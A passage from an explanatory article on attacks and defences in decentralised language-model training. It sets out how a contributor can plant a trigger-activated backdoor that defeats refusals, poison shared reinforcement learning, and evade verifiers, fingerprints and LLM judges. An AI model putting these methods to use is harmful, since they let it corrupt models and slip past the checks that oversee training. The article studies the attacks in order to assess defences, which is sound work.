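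They fine-tuned several language models across six machines and varied the share of training steps under attack. When they attacked 70% of the steps, both the forward and the backward attack raised the perplexity of OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, from 41 to about 3,580 on web text. At 30%, the backward attack raised it to 355, but with the forward attack it was 38, slightly better than with no attack.

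That odd result probably reflects a weak baseline. The paper's earlier version, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), explains that Lu and colleagues had switched off dropout, a common technique that stops a network from memorising its training data. The undisturbed models overfitted badly, and occasional interference may have helped the others.

An organiser would notice a perplexity in the thousands, but finding the culprit is harder, because bad activations pass through every later slice of the model and make honest contributors' machines produce strange output too.

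### A backdoor in one slice

Earlier attempts at a hidden attack come from split learning, in which owners of private data hold one part of a network and a server holds the rest. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tried to plant a backdoor from the server's side and found the network highly resistant. In *Dullahan* (2024), the server instead behaves properly until training ends, then changes the parameters of its own part.

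In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) also changed the attacker's own parameters, but while a pipeline was still training. As far as they know, theirs is the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism.

The attacker prepares in advance. It takes the public model that the run will start from, freezes every slice except the one it expects to hold, and trains that slice until the whole model answers harmful requests if they contain a trigger word and refuses them otherwise. It then subtracts the original slice from the altered one:

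$$d = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

During the run, the attacker trains its slice as instructed but occasionally adds a small fraction of $d$ to it, until it has added all of $d$. Adding $d$ instead of swapping in the prepared slice preserves most of what the slice has learned from honest training. The attacker doesn't need to falsify any activations, because it sends the altered slice's true output.

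Ersoy and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, while fine-tuning it on conversations about finance. They divided its 16 layers into four equal slices and gave the attacker the second slice. With the trigger, the share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from 80% to 6%. Validation loss, measured on finance conversations held back from training, hardly changed. The starting figure is only 80% because the model fine-tuned without an attack also gave some unsafe answers, possibly caused by the fine-tuning.

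They then trained the finished model further on safe responses to harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the test requests. When the attacker had added the whole difference at once, the same safety training erased the backdoor.

Adding the difference gradually may not be what made the backdoor last. The attacker made the single large change at the start of fine-tuning but made the last of the small changes much later, so honest training had less time to undo them. Testing one large change at that later point would help separate the two explanations. The safety training also used a learning rate only a tenth of that used for the finance data, and stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor.

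### How far the result extends

The experiment used one small model, and the attacker held a quarter of its layers. A contributor to a pipeline with 16 slices would hold far less, and nobody has shown that a part that small is enough for the attack.

The attacker also has to know the starting model and which layers it will hold. Neither requirement protects fine-tuning much. Ersoy and colleagues argue that such runs can realistically use only public models, since strangers have to hold the parameters, and an attacker unsure of its position could prepare a difference for every possible slice. The attack is harder when a model is trained from scratch, because there is no finished model from which to prepare the difference, and a contributor sees only its own layers unless the organiser publishes saved copies.

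Finally, the attacker was the only machine holding its slice of the model. If eight machines held the same layers and averaged their parameters, each of the attacker's additions would shrink to an eighth of its size. The attacker could multiply the addition by eight to compensate, as in model replacement, but an averaging rule that limits the size of updates might then suppress it. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences and left countermeasures to future work.

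### Duplicate slices

Lu and colleagues proposed a defence in which each machine also carries a copy of its predecessor's layers. Suppose that machines 4, 5 and 6 hold consecutive slices. The check on machine 5 works like this:

1. Machine 5 sends machine 6 both its output and the input it claims to have received.
2. Machine 4 sends machine 6 the output it gave to machine 5. If this differs from the claimed input, somebody has lied.
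3. Machine 6 runs the input through its copy of machine 5's layers and compares the result with machine 5's output.

If either comparison fails, machine 6 raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't identify the culprit, because machine 4 may have sent two different versions or machine 6 may be making a false accusation. Lu and colleagues therefore route all the data through a trusted server, which leaves only machines 5 and 6 as suspects. The server then skips both slices for that step instead of restarting the step.

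The paper claims that this detects every attack, but it supports the claim with a logical argument and doesn't measure detection separately. The argument assumes a single attacker. If the same person owns machines 5 and 6, machine 6 can leave machine 5's attack unreported, and machine 7 won't catch it because it checks only machine 6's layers.

The defence kept training effective when half the steps were under forward attack. On web text, OPT-350M reached a perplexity of 35 with the defence and 3,564 without it. The defended models did better than the models trained without attacks, which were a weak baseline, so we can't tell from these results whether skipping slices harms a well-trained model.

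Duplication also uses memory, which is scarce on gaming cards, and repeats much of the computation. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full set of duplicates would halve a network's training speed.

### Running averages

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis designed SENTINEL to avoid repeating the computation. They place trusted machines called verifiers between the slices. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all the machines that hold a slice, and another of the gradients. It calculates these averages in the same way as the momentum in Karimireddy and colleagues' defence. Individual activations depend on the text, but the average over many batches shows what is normal for the slice.

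The verifier measures how far each new submission is from this average in four ways, including the average size of the difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It bases its limits on how much recent honest submissions have varied. A machine loses its place if it exceeds a limit five times, and is banned immediately for an extreme violation. When the verifier catches a bad activation, it warns later verifiers so that they don't blame honest machines further along.

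The design requires honest machines to hold the first and last layers and to run the early part of training alone, for 1,000 steps in most of the tests. It also assumes that attackers hold fewer than half of the places in every slice.

In the main tests, 128 machines trained a 600-million-parameter model split into 16 slices, with eight machines per slice. Two of every eight machines were attackers. The table gives some of the results. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

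| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations with every sign reversed | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations that were all zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Noise instead of gradients | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

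SENTINEL therefore stops both of Lu and colleagues' attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses do little harm, and they prove under simplified conditions that the verifier's strictness limits the harm from undetected tampering. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means perplexity is about 19% higher, which might be enough for a saboteur.

The running average was essential. In one test, a verifier that compared activations only with the current step's average still caught every attacker, but more than three-quarters of the machines it accused were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25.

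SENTINEL's results were less consistent on larger models. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught none of the attackers who added noise to their activations, although the loss stayed close to normal. In another test on that model, most of the machines it flagged were honest. On a model with four billion parameters and 176 machines, it caught 69% of attackers using a mixture of methods, and the loss ended only 0.05 above normal.

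The tests also spread the attackers evenly across the slices. If an organiser instead assigned 32 attackers and 96 honest machines to the 16 slices at random, the chance that attackers would hold at least half of at least one slice would be over 80%. Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for an honest majority in every slice, but with eight machines per slice, it can't give 99% confidence for any number of attackers. With 100 machines per slice, it would allow about 490 attackers among 1,600 machines.

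### Defences against the gradual backdoor

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their defence against the gradual backdoor, and the latter explicitly exclude backdoors from SENTINEL's scope. The closest test of SENTINEL used attackers who knew how the verifier worked, kept their own running averages and pushed their signals steadily in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught all of them, but their attack was meant to wreck the model, and it doubled the loss without a defence.

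A backdoored slice would probably be much harder for SENTINEL to catch. The slice should behave almost normally on text without the trigger, and the trigger never has to appear in the training text. The verifier could measure only the side effects of each small change, and its limits adjust during training. If the attacker alone holds the slice, as in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the running average would come entirely from the attacker's output once the honest start was over.

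Duplicate slices might work better, depending on how machine 6 keeps its copy up to date. If it calculates every update itself, the attacker's additions will make machine 5's copy differ from its own. If it fetches the parameters from machine 5, it will copy the backdoor too. The comparison also has to tolerate rounding differences, so it might miss a small addition.

*SecureSplit* (2026) defends against backdoors in split learning. It filters suspicious activations sent by the people who hold the data and the first layers, but it wasn't designed for an attacker who holds the middle layers.

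Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe a permissionless pipeline with a check that looks more promising. A validator copies a random contributor's slice, secretly repeats its training and compares the activations. Because the validator calculates the updates too, its copy doesn't receive the attacker's additions. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. If the attacker's changes add an error at right angles to the correct activations, with relative size $r$, the similarity is

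$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

so even a 10% error gives 0.995. The validator also takes a fresh copy of the slice at the start of each checking period. Anything the attacker added earlier, and that survived averaging with other machines, is then part of the validator's copy too, and only the newest addition can cause a mismatch.

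## Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

In shared reinforcement learning, contributors submit written answers instead of updates or activations. For maths and coding, a simple program can score these answers by comparing the final result with the correct one or running tests on the code.

Answers can still carry poison, because the program checks only the result while the model learns from the whole answer. Sanderson and colleagues consider training checked by a program essentially immune to poisoned ratings when one trusted party runs it, because nobody rates the answers.

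### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many of these runs use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, which together form a group. Answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group, a number known as its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

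Here $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58$$

If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

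The update tries to increase the following sum for each answer $a_i$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the question $q$ and the tokens before it:

$$\frac{A_i}{|a_i|}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid q, a_{i,<t})$$

GRPO applies the same advantage $A_i$ to every token in an answer, so it doesn't distinguish the steps that made the answer correct from the rest. This normally does little harm, because an irrelevant remark that appears about as often in wrong answers as in correct ones is rewarded and punished about equally. But if a contributor puts the same remark in every correct answer, it is rewarded more than it is punished, and the model learns it along with the solution.

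The update also strongly reinforces words the model would almost never write. If the model currently gives a token probability $p$, the update raises that token's score in proportion to $A_i(1-p)$, which is close to $A_i$ when $p$ is small.

### Four attacks

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) carried out what they believe are the first attacks on decentralised GRPO. In their set-up, participants exchange answers, and each one scores them and updates its own copy of the model. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters and made one participant in four malicious. Each iteration had 32 questions with 12 answers each. The table shows how far the malicious behaviour spread to the honest participants' models within 100 iterations, averaged over five repeats.

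| What the attacker tried to teach | Result in honest participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Insert the phrase "Hail to the Thief" | Nearly 100% of answers within about 40 iterations |
| Write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% |
| Import the attacker's library in program code | Over 50% |
| Write longer answers | Length more than doubled |

Some answers counted as failures of the false-arithmetic attack contained a different mistake, such as 2 + 2 = 3. The honest models also became much worse at questions involving these sums.

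The library import had the lowest success rate, partly because the models could often solve a problem without the library's functions. It may still be the most dangerous of the four, because the attacker can keep the library harmless during training and change it once people are using the model.

In the length attack, the attacker asks the current model the same question many times and submits the longest correct answer. This makes the finished model more expensive to run, and it requires no false or irrelevant text.

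The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer. Blagoev and colleagues found that keeping the correct answers secret, so that an attacker can't be sure of earning a reward, did not prevent the phrase and length attacks. The attackers generated several solutions, assumed that the most common result was correct, and did just as well as when they knew the answers.

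### Control of the whole group

An attacker's influence depends on who writes the other answers in the group. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the answers contain poison and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each poisoned answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, so their combined weight in the group is

$$f\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

This is greatest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned, and is still 0.4 when only a fifth are. An attacker who writes the whole group can make sure the other answers are wrong.

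If participants share each group, the attacker's answers are scored against honest ones. Suppose the attacker writes three of 12 answers and gets all three right. If the nine honest answers are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If six of the nine are correct, the advantage falls to 0.58, and the six clean answers get the same advantage, which trains the model to answer correctly without the poison. If all 12 are correct, the attack has no effect. Sharing groups should therefore protect better as the model improves.

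Participants who write whole groups may also be able to choose their questions. The false arithmetic attack depends on this choice, because the attacker needs questions that naturally involve 2 + 2 or 2 × 2.

Blagoev and colleagues found that this attack remained almost as successful when they reduced the proportion of malicious participants. The phrase attack, which they tested with shared groups, failed when that proportion was very low. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of sharing, but their results are consistent with the calculation. Sharing also fails if one person joins under enough names to write most of a group's answers.

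### Filtering answers

Training can include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Blagoev and colleagues found that this penalty gave little protection and slowed honest learning. They also advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because a model just starting to learn a task depends on its few correct answers.

One of the two proposed defences checks whether the model could plausibly have generated each token. Honest participants choose every token from the model's 50 most likely options. The receiver runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token falls outside the top 50. This stopped the inserted phrase and the library import. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also didn't stop the long answers, which the model itself had generated. The check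 requires all participants to have the same model.

The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads each answer, writes a criticism and gives a verdict, and the reward becomes

$$r_i = r_{\text{task}}\times r_{\text{judge}}$$

where $r_{\text{judge}}$ is 0 for a rejected answer and 1 otherwise. The table shows what share of answers each version of the judge accepted.

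| Judge | False arithmetic | Inserted phrase | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with criticism | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, with criticism | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, with criticism | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that best detected the phrase also rejected a quarter of the honest answers, which were good solutions taken from the dataset. These rejections waste work and can also harm training. A correct answer with a reward of 0 gets a negative advantage if others in its group succeed, so GRPO trains the model away from it. The largest judge accepted nearly all the honest answers but often missed the phrase, perhaps because it mainly assessed the mathematics.

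During training, the 14-billion-parameter judge completely stopped the phrase and import attacks. The false arithmetic spread until about iteration 50, after which the models unlearned it. The claim in the paper's abstract that the defences prevent everything except the length attack is therefore overstated. For long answers, Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task. They also tried using the model in training as its own judge, but it wasn't rewarded for correct verdicts and ended up accepting everything.

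None of these attackers tried to get past the defences. A real attacker could add text designed to persuade the judge and, because the judge was a public model, could first test answers on a private copy. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples, written to look like ordinary maths exercises, among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge found none of the poisoned examples. That experiment concerned fine-tuning, but a judge in reinforcement learning would face the same difficulty with poison that reads like a normal solution.

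### Fingerprints of the model

Organisers also need to know whether contributors are using the right model. A free-rider can save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. *INTELLECT-2* describes how the company Prime Intellect dealt with this when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone could join to produce answers, but trusted validators checked them and a trusted cluster did the training. Producing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing power as the training.

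The main check, TOPLOC, takes a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. A different model would produce different activations for the same text. The check works like this:

1. The contributor downloads the current parameters and compares their hash with the one from the training cluster.
2. While the model writes an answer, the contributor's software records activations from the last layer at intervals of 32 tokens. It keeps the 128 largest values and their positions.
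3. The software finds a polynomial $P$ for which $P(\text{position})=\text{value}$ at all 128 positions. Its coefficients are the fingerprint. At two bytes each, 128 coefficients take up 256 bytes, or 8 bytes per token.
4. The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model, finds the largest activations and compares them with the values that $P$ gives at those positions.

The model writes an answer one token at a time, but the validator can process all the tokens together. According to *INTELLECT-2*, this makes checking up to 100 times faster than writing, and producing the fingerprints slows contributors by only about 1%. The validators also checked only a random sample of the answers, usually in less than a minute.

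Different GPUs round numbers differently, so a hash of the exact activations would reject many honest answers. TOPLOC instead checks the largest activations, which rounding affects relatively little, and accepts small differences in them. Researchers disagree about how much cheating this tolerance lets through. *INTELLECT-2* says TOPLOC reliably detects quantised models, whereas Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that its single threshold misses changes as small as quantisation. The two claims may refer to different degrees of quantisation.

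Karvonen and colleagues propose a competing fingerprint built from random combinations of the activations. Using two tokens, it could distinguish a model quantised to four bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen dishonest sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from a later Prime Intellect project that generated training data. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs took part and produced four million samples. An upgraded TOPLOC led to 37 penalties, which the company gives as a false positive rate of

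$$\frac{37}{4{,}000{,}000}=0.000925\%$$

This calculation treats all 37 as honest mistakes. If some were real cheats, the false-alarm rate was lower. That rate doesn't measure how many cheats went undetected, which matters more to an organiser worried about poisoning.

The project also split large models into slices across several machines. If the final output passed the check, the validator accepted the whole group's work. Otherwise, it replayed the slices to find the first faulty machine. This addresses the problem Lu and colleagues had with assigning blame in pipelines.

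### Who chose the words

A valid fingerprint shows that the right model has processed a text, but the model may not have written it. A free-rider can have a small model write the answer and then run the large model over it once, which is quick for the same reason that checking is quick. A saboteur can do the same with an answer written by hand. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe such fingerprints as evidence that a text can be reconstructed, rather than that the model generated it. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the original TOPLOC had this weakness.

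*INTELLECT-2* describes several further checks:

- **Choice of tokens.** If the large model wrote the text, the tokens should mostly be ones to which it gives a high probability. Text from a smaller model has a second cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero.
- **Ending.** Short answers cost less to produce, so a contributor might stop early. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gives a probability above 0.1.
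- **Questions.** A formula selects the questions from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of answers files already submitted. Contributors can't pick easy questions, and a contributor who discards a batch gets the same questions again.
- **Reported values.** Rewards and advantages must lie within set limits, and the file must have the right format.

If a file fails, the validators reject it, and the contributor is penalised and removed from the run.

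These rules work better against free-riders than against saboteurs. Five planted words among thousands of honest ones would hardly change the overall pattern of probabilities. Someone who can create addresses freely might also try many until one leads to convenient questions.

The scoring may be a larger weakness. Contributors ran the tests for programming tasks on their own machines and reported the rewards. A limit on the range of rewards wouldn't catch a reward of 1 reported for a program that had failed. Contributors also reported advantages, which can only be calculated from the rewards of a whole group. They therefore apparently wrote whole groups of answers, which is the arrangement that favours an attacker.

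The run did have some protection against the length attack, although Prime Intellect added it for another reason. Each question came with a target length $l_{\text{target}}$, so that users could later control how long the model reasons. For an answer of length $l$, the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003\,\lvert l_{\text{target}}-l\rvert$$

An answer 3,000 tokens over the target therefore lost 0.9 of its reward, nearly as much as a wrong answer.

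### Repeating the random draw

A stricter check is possible if contributors can't choose their own randomness. A language model gives every possible token a score $\ell_i$, and a common way to choose the next token is

$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)$$

where each $g_i$ is a random number from a particular distribution and $T$, the temperature, controls how varied the text is. If the $g_i$ come from an agreed seed, the validator can repeat the draw.

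Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" the model gives "4" a score of 5 and "5" a score of 1, with $T=1$ and no other candidates. It would write "5" with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{4}}\approx 1.8\%$$

The top-50 check accepts "5" every time. With a fixed seed, "5" is correct only in the 1.8% of draws that select it, except when rounding could change the outcome of a near tie. A fixed seed would also prevent an attacker from redrawing until a long answer appeared, as in the length attack, provided the attacker couldn't choose the seed.

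Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of check and found that over 98% of honest tokens matched the validator's. For the rest, they measured how far the submitted token fell short of the token the validator would have chosen, and averaged this over many tokens. With 300 tokens, they detected a four-bit model with an AUC above 0.999. The check was worse at detecting a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, when the honest answers for one larger model came from two types of GPU.

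Averages are poor at detecting a short planted phrase in a long answer. Karvonen and colleagues also describe scores that give more weight to rare, large differences, which would probably suit an organiser better. Blagoev and colleagues point out that the check would be perfect if everyone had the same model and every machine's operations were reproducible to the last bit.

Prime Intellect added a check of this kind to the second version of TOPLOC, which it used when generating the four million samples. Other systems still rely on internal activations. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a fingerprint of 32 activations per token, compressed to four bytes, that is meant to catch answers from an outdated or altered model. *VeriLLM* (2025) lets any participant do the checking, with a reported overhead of about 1%,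 and *TensorCommitments* (2026) binds contributors to both the activations and the model's parameters.

Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest guarantee but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days.

### Honest answers can still carry poison

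Even a perfect check of this kind proves only that the right model wrote the answer by the agreed method, not that the answer is harmless. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the questions instead of the answers. Their poisoned questions combined a harmful request with a task that a program could score, so that the model tended to earn the reward only if it complied with the request. The model wrote all the answers itself, so checks on their origin would have found nothing wrong.

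They mixed 200 such questions into datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on maths, the models gave harmful answers to between 64% and 76% of the test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones, and their maths scores were similar.

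In INTELLECT-2, the organiser supplied the questions, so contributors couldn't have used this attack. But Prime Intellect has invited outsiders to contribute new tasks and the programs that score them. If a run accepts these, its organiser has to inspect them as carefully as the answers.

Checking which model generated an answer can also miss poison from an earlier stage. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiment, once the false arithmetic had spread, the honest participants' own models generated it. A validator with the same poisoned model would confirm that these answers came from that model, and might even reject a corrected one.

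## Paying contributors by how much they lower the loss

Fingerprints and repeated random draws help a validator check whether a contributor followed the agreed procedure. A validator can also ignore the procedure and apply the contributor's update to a copy of the model, measure whether the predictions improve, and pay the contributor accordingly. Gauntlet, the scoring system Lidin and colleagues built for their permissionless runs, works this way.

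Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for several kinds of AI work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of the network's payments, calls Bittensor the largest decentralised AI project by market value, at about 2.12 billion dollars. The network is divided into "subnets", each with its own task and rules. Templar, on Subnet 3, trained language models.

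Lidin and colleagues chose to judge results because a validator that accepts only the exact calculation it prescribed has to reject a contributor who improves on it, for instance by training on more data than the rules require. Gauntlet pays that contributor more. The organisers supplied a basic training program, but according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the subnet, contributors who ran it unchanged lost their places.

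### Loss before and after an update

In each round, contributors publish their updates in cloud storage that everyone in the run can read. The validator picks a few contributors at random, takes a random sample $D$ of the training data, and calculates for each contributor $p$

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p,\, D)$$

Here $\Delta_p$ is the update and $\beta$ is the size of the trial step. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.497 after it, the score is 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score. Lidin and colleagues keep $\beta$ below the learning rate of the real training step because a single update is noisier than an average of many. With larger trial steps, more updates got negative scores and the rankings became inconsistent.

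A contributor's score can also vary a lot between consecutive rounds, even if the contributor works in exactly the same way. The ranking within a round is more reliable, and contributors who process more data tend to rank higher. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the contributors it tests. It ranks them by loss score and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that is similar to chess ratings. This lets it compare contributors it has never tested in the same round.

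Ranking discards the size of the differences between updates. If the validator tests five contributors, one must come last, and its rating falls by the same amount whether its update was slightly less useful than the others or ruined the model.

### Assigned data against copying

The loss rating alone would reward copied and duplicated updates as much as original ones. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own portion of the data in every round. Training usually improves a model more on the text it has just seen than on other text, so the validator calculates the loss score on both the assigned data and random data, then adjusts a running data score $\mu_p$:

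$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped less. The memory factor $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. Lidin and colleagues don't give its value, but suppose it is 0.9. A contributor who starts at 0 and passes ten checks in a row then reaches

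$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

A copier's update comes from somebody else's data, so it lowers the loss on the copier's assigned data no more than on random text. The copier passes about half its checks, and its data score typically stays within 0.23 of 0. A memory factor of 0.99 would narrow that to 0.07, but an honest newcomer would then need about 105 passes in a row to reach 0.65.

The same test gives some protection against duplicate identities. If one participant registers under ten names, each name is assigned different data, and an update trained on one assignment should do well only under that name. But the participant could train a single update on all ten assignments and send it under every name. That update would probably pass more often than not, and the run might count it ten times, because the test measures how well an update fits its assigned data and doesn't check whether other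 names sent the same one.

### Fast checks

Loss tests take time because the validator has to run the model. The validator can run faster checks on many more contributors, and it always includes everyone in the current top group. A contributor fails these checks if it posts its update outside a short time window, posts nothing, or uses the wrong format.

Contributors also send two values from each block of parameters in their copy of the model. The validator compares these $N$ values with its own:

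$$\text{SyncScore}=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}}-\theta_i^{\text{contributor}}\right|$$

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, everyone kept only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so each round moved every parameter up or down by the learning rate $\alpha$. The score therefore roughly counts how many rounds a contributor's copy has fallen behind, and a contributor fails if it is above 3. Contributors themselves report the values used to compute the score, and a dishonest one could copy them from someone whose model is up to date, so the check is probably better at catching faulty machines than dishonest contributors.

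For each failure, the validator multiplies the data score by 0.75. Four failures leave

$$0.75^4\approx 0.32$$

or 32% of the original score, so a contributor with 0.65 drops to about 0.21.

### From scores to payment

The final score is the product of the two long-term measures:

$$S_p=\mu_p\times\text{LossRating}_p$$

To calculate payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score in the run from everyone's, squares the results and divides by their total:

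$$x_p=\frac{(S_p-S_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (S_k-S_{\min})^2}$$

Suppose an honest contributor and a copier both have a loss rating of 30, with data scores of 0.65 and 0.05. Their final scores are 19.5 and 1.5. If the lowest score in the run is 0, the copier earns only 0.6% as much as the honest contributor. If the lowest score is −5 instead, subtracting it raises both scores, and the copier earns 7% as much. That is still a poor return, but it could add up for someone who can register many names cheaply.

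Lidin and colleagues square the scores to discourage people from splitting their hardware among several names. Whether this works depends on how fast the score grows with computing power. Let $s(n)$ be a contributor's score above the minimum when it uses $n$ GPUs. An owner of ten GPUs does better with a single name only if

$$s(10)^2>10\,s(1)^2, \quad\text{or}\quad s(10)>3.2\,s(1)$$

In a simulation, a contributor who processed twice as much data as the others got a clearly higher rating. Lidin and colleagues don't show that scores rise fast enough with the amount of data processed for a contributor to do better under one name than by splitting the work across several.

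The scores also determine whose updates reach the model. Each of the top $G$ contributors gets a weight of $1/G$ in the average, and everyone else gets zero. A saboteur who barely makes the top $G$ therefore has as much influence as the best contributor.

### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

Templar trained its 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators tested five contributors and everyone averaged the updates from the top 15. According to Learn Bittensor, each round lasted 84 seconds and about 200 GPUs took part.

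Fifteen contributors running the basic program would have processed 120 billion tokens in total. Lidin and colleagues couldn't observe what contributors did on their own machines, so they estimate the actual figure at 100 to 200 billion. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on 120 billion tokens using AdamW, a standard method. The open run's loss fell faster during the first half, but the finished models performed about equally well. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the open model scored 71.4% and the AdamW model 71.9%.

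This is good evidence that paying by loss can attract useful work from strangers. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, since the open run may have used considerably more data. It also provides little evidence about cheating. In the simulations, the ratings correctly separated an ordinary contributor, one with twice the data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but none of them copied updates or attacked the model.

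### Covenant-72B

The Templar team, later called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet again for the Covenant-72B run. Lidin and colleagues reported on it in March 2026. The table compares the two runs.

| | 1.2-billion-parameter run | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 to 200 billion tokens, estimated | About 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Usual hardware per contributor | An H100 | At least eight B200s |
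| Updates averaged per round | 15 | Up to 20; 16.9 on average |
| Limit on the size of an update | Every update scaled to the same size | Updates scaled relative to the median size |

An average of 24.4 contributors were active in each round, so a contributor with the right hardware had to outperform fewer than a third of the others to get its update into the model. The hardware was the greater obstacle, because few people own eight data-centre GPUs.

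At least 70 distinct identities contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one person can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 people.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, 80.6% against 84.3%. These scores at least rule out serious general damage to the model.

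Covenant AI wrote in its progress report *Checkpoint-One* that it could usually tell when contributors had become faster. It then shortened the time they had for each round. This made the estimates of training data more reliable but also reduced the advantage contributors gained from working faster.

### The Christmas attack

Lidin and colleagues warn of the danger of oversized updates, and Learn Bittensor describes an attack of this kind on Templar. On Christmas Day, probably in 2024, somebody sent updates containing very large values and disrupted the whole subnet. The developers spent 48 hours on repairs and later strengthened the defences.

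In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, contributors scaled every update to the same length before averaging:

$$\hat{\Delta}_p=\frac{\Delta_p}{\lVert\Delta_p\rVert}$$

More precisely, they scaled the compressed updates they received. In Covenant-72B, they used the median length as the reference. If five updates have lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20, the median is 1.0 and the last update shrinks to about a twentieth of its length. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of bad contributors in the earlier run and didn't slow training in a simulation with only honest contributors. They didn't use more elaborate averaging rules because many of these add a lot of work or slow the model's progress.

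Scaling limits a saboteur's share of the average but doesn't make the update harmless. With 15 equal contributors, each has a weight of 6.7%.

### Living off a good record

Most updates enter the average without a loss test. In a run with 50 contributors, a validator that tests five per round reaches each one about once every ten rounds, or every 14 minutes at Templar's pace. Between tests, contributors stay in the top group based on their earlier work.

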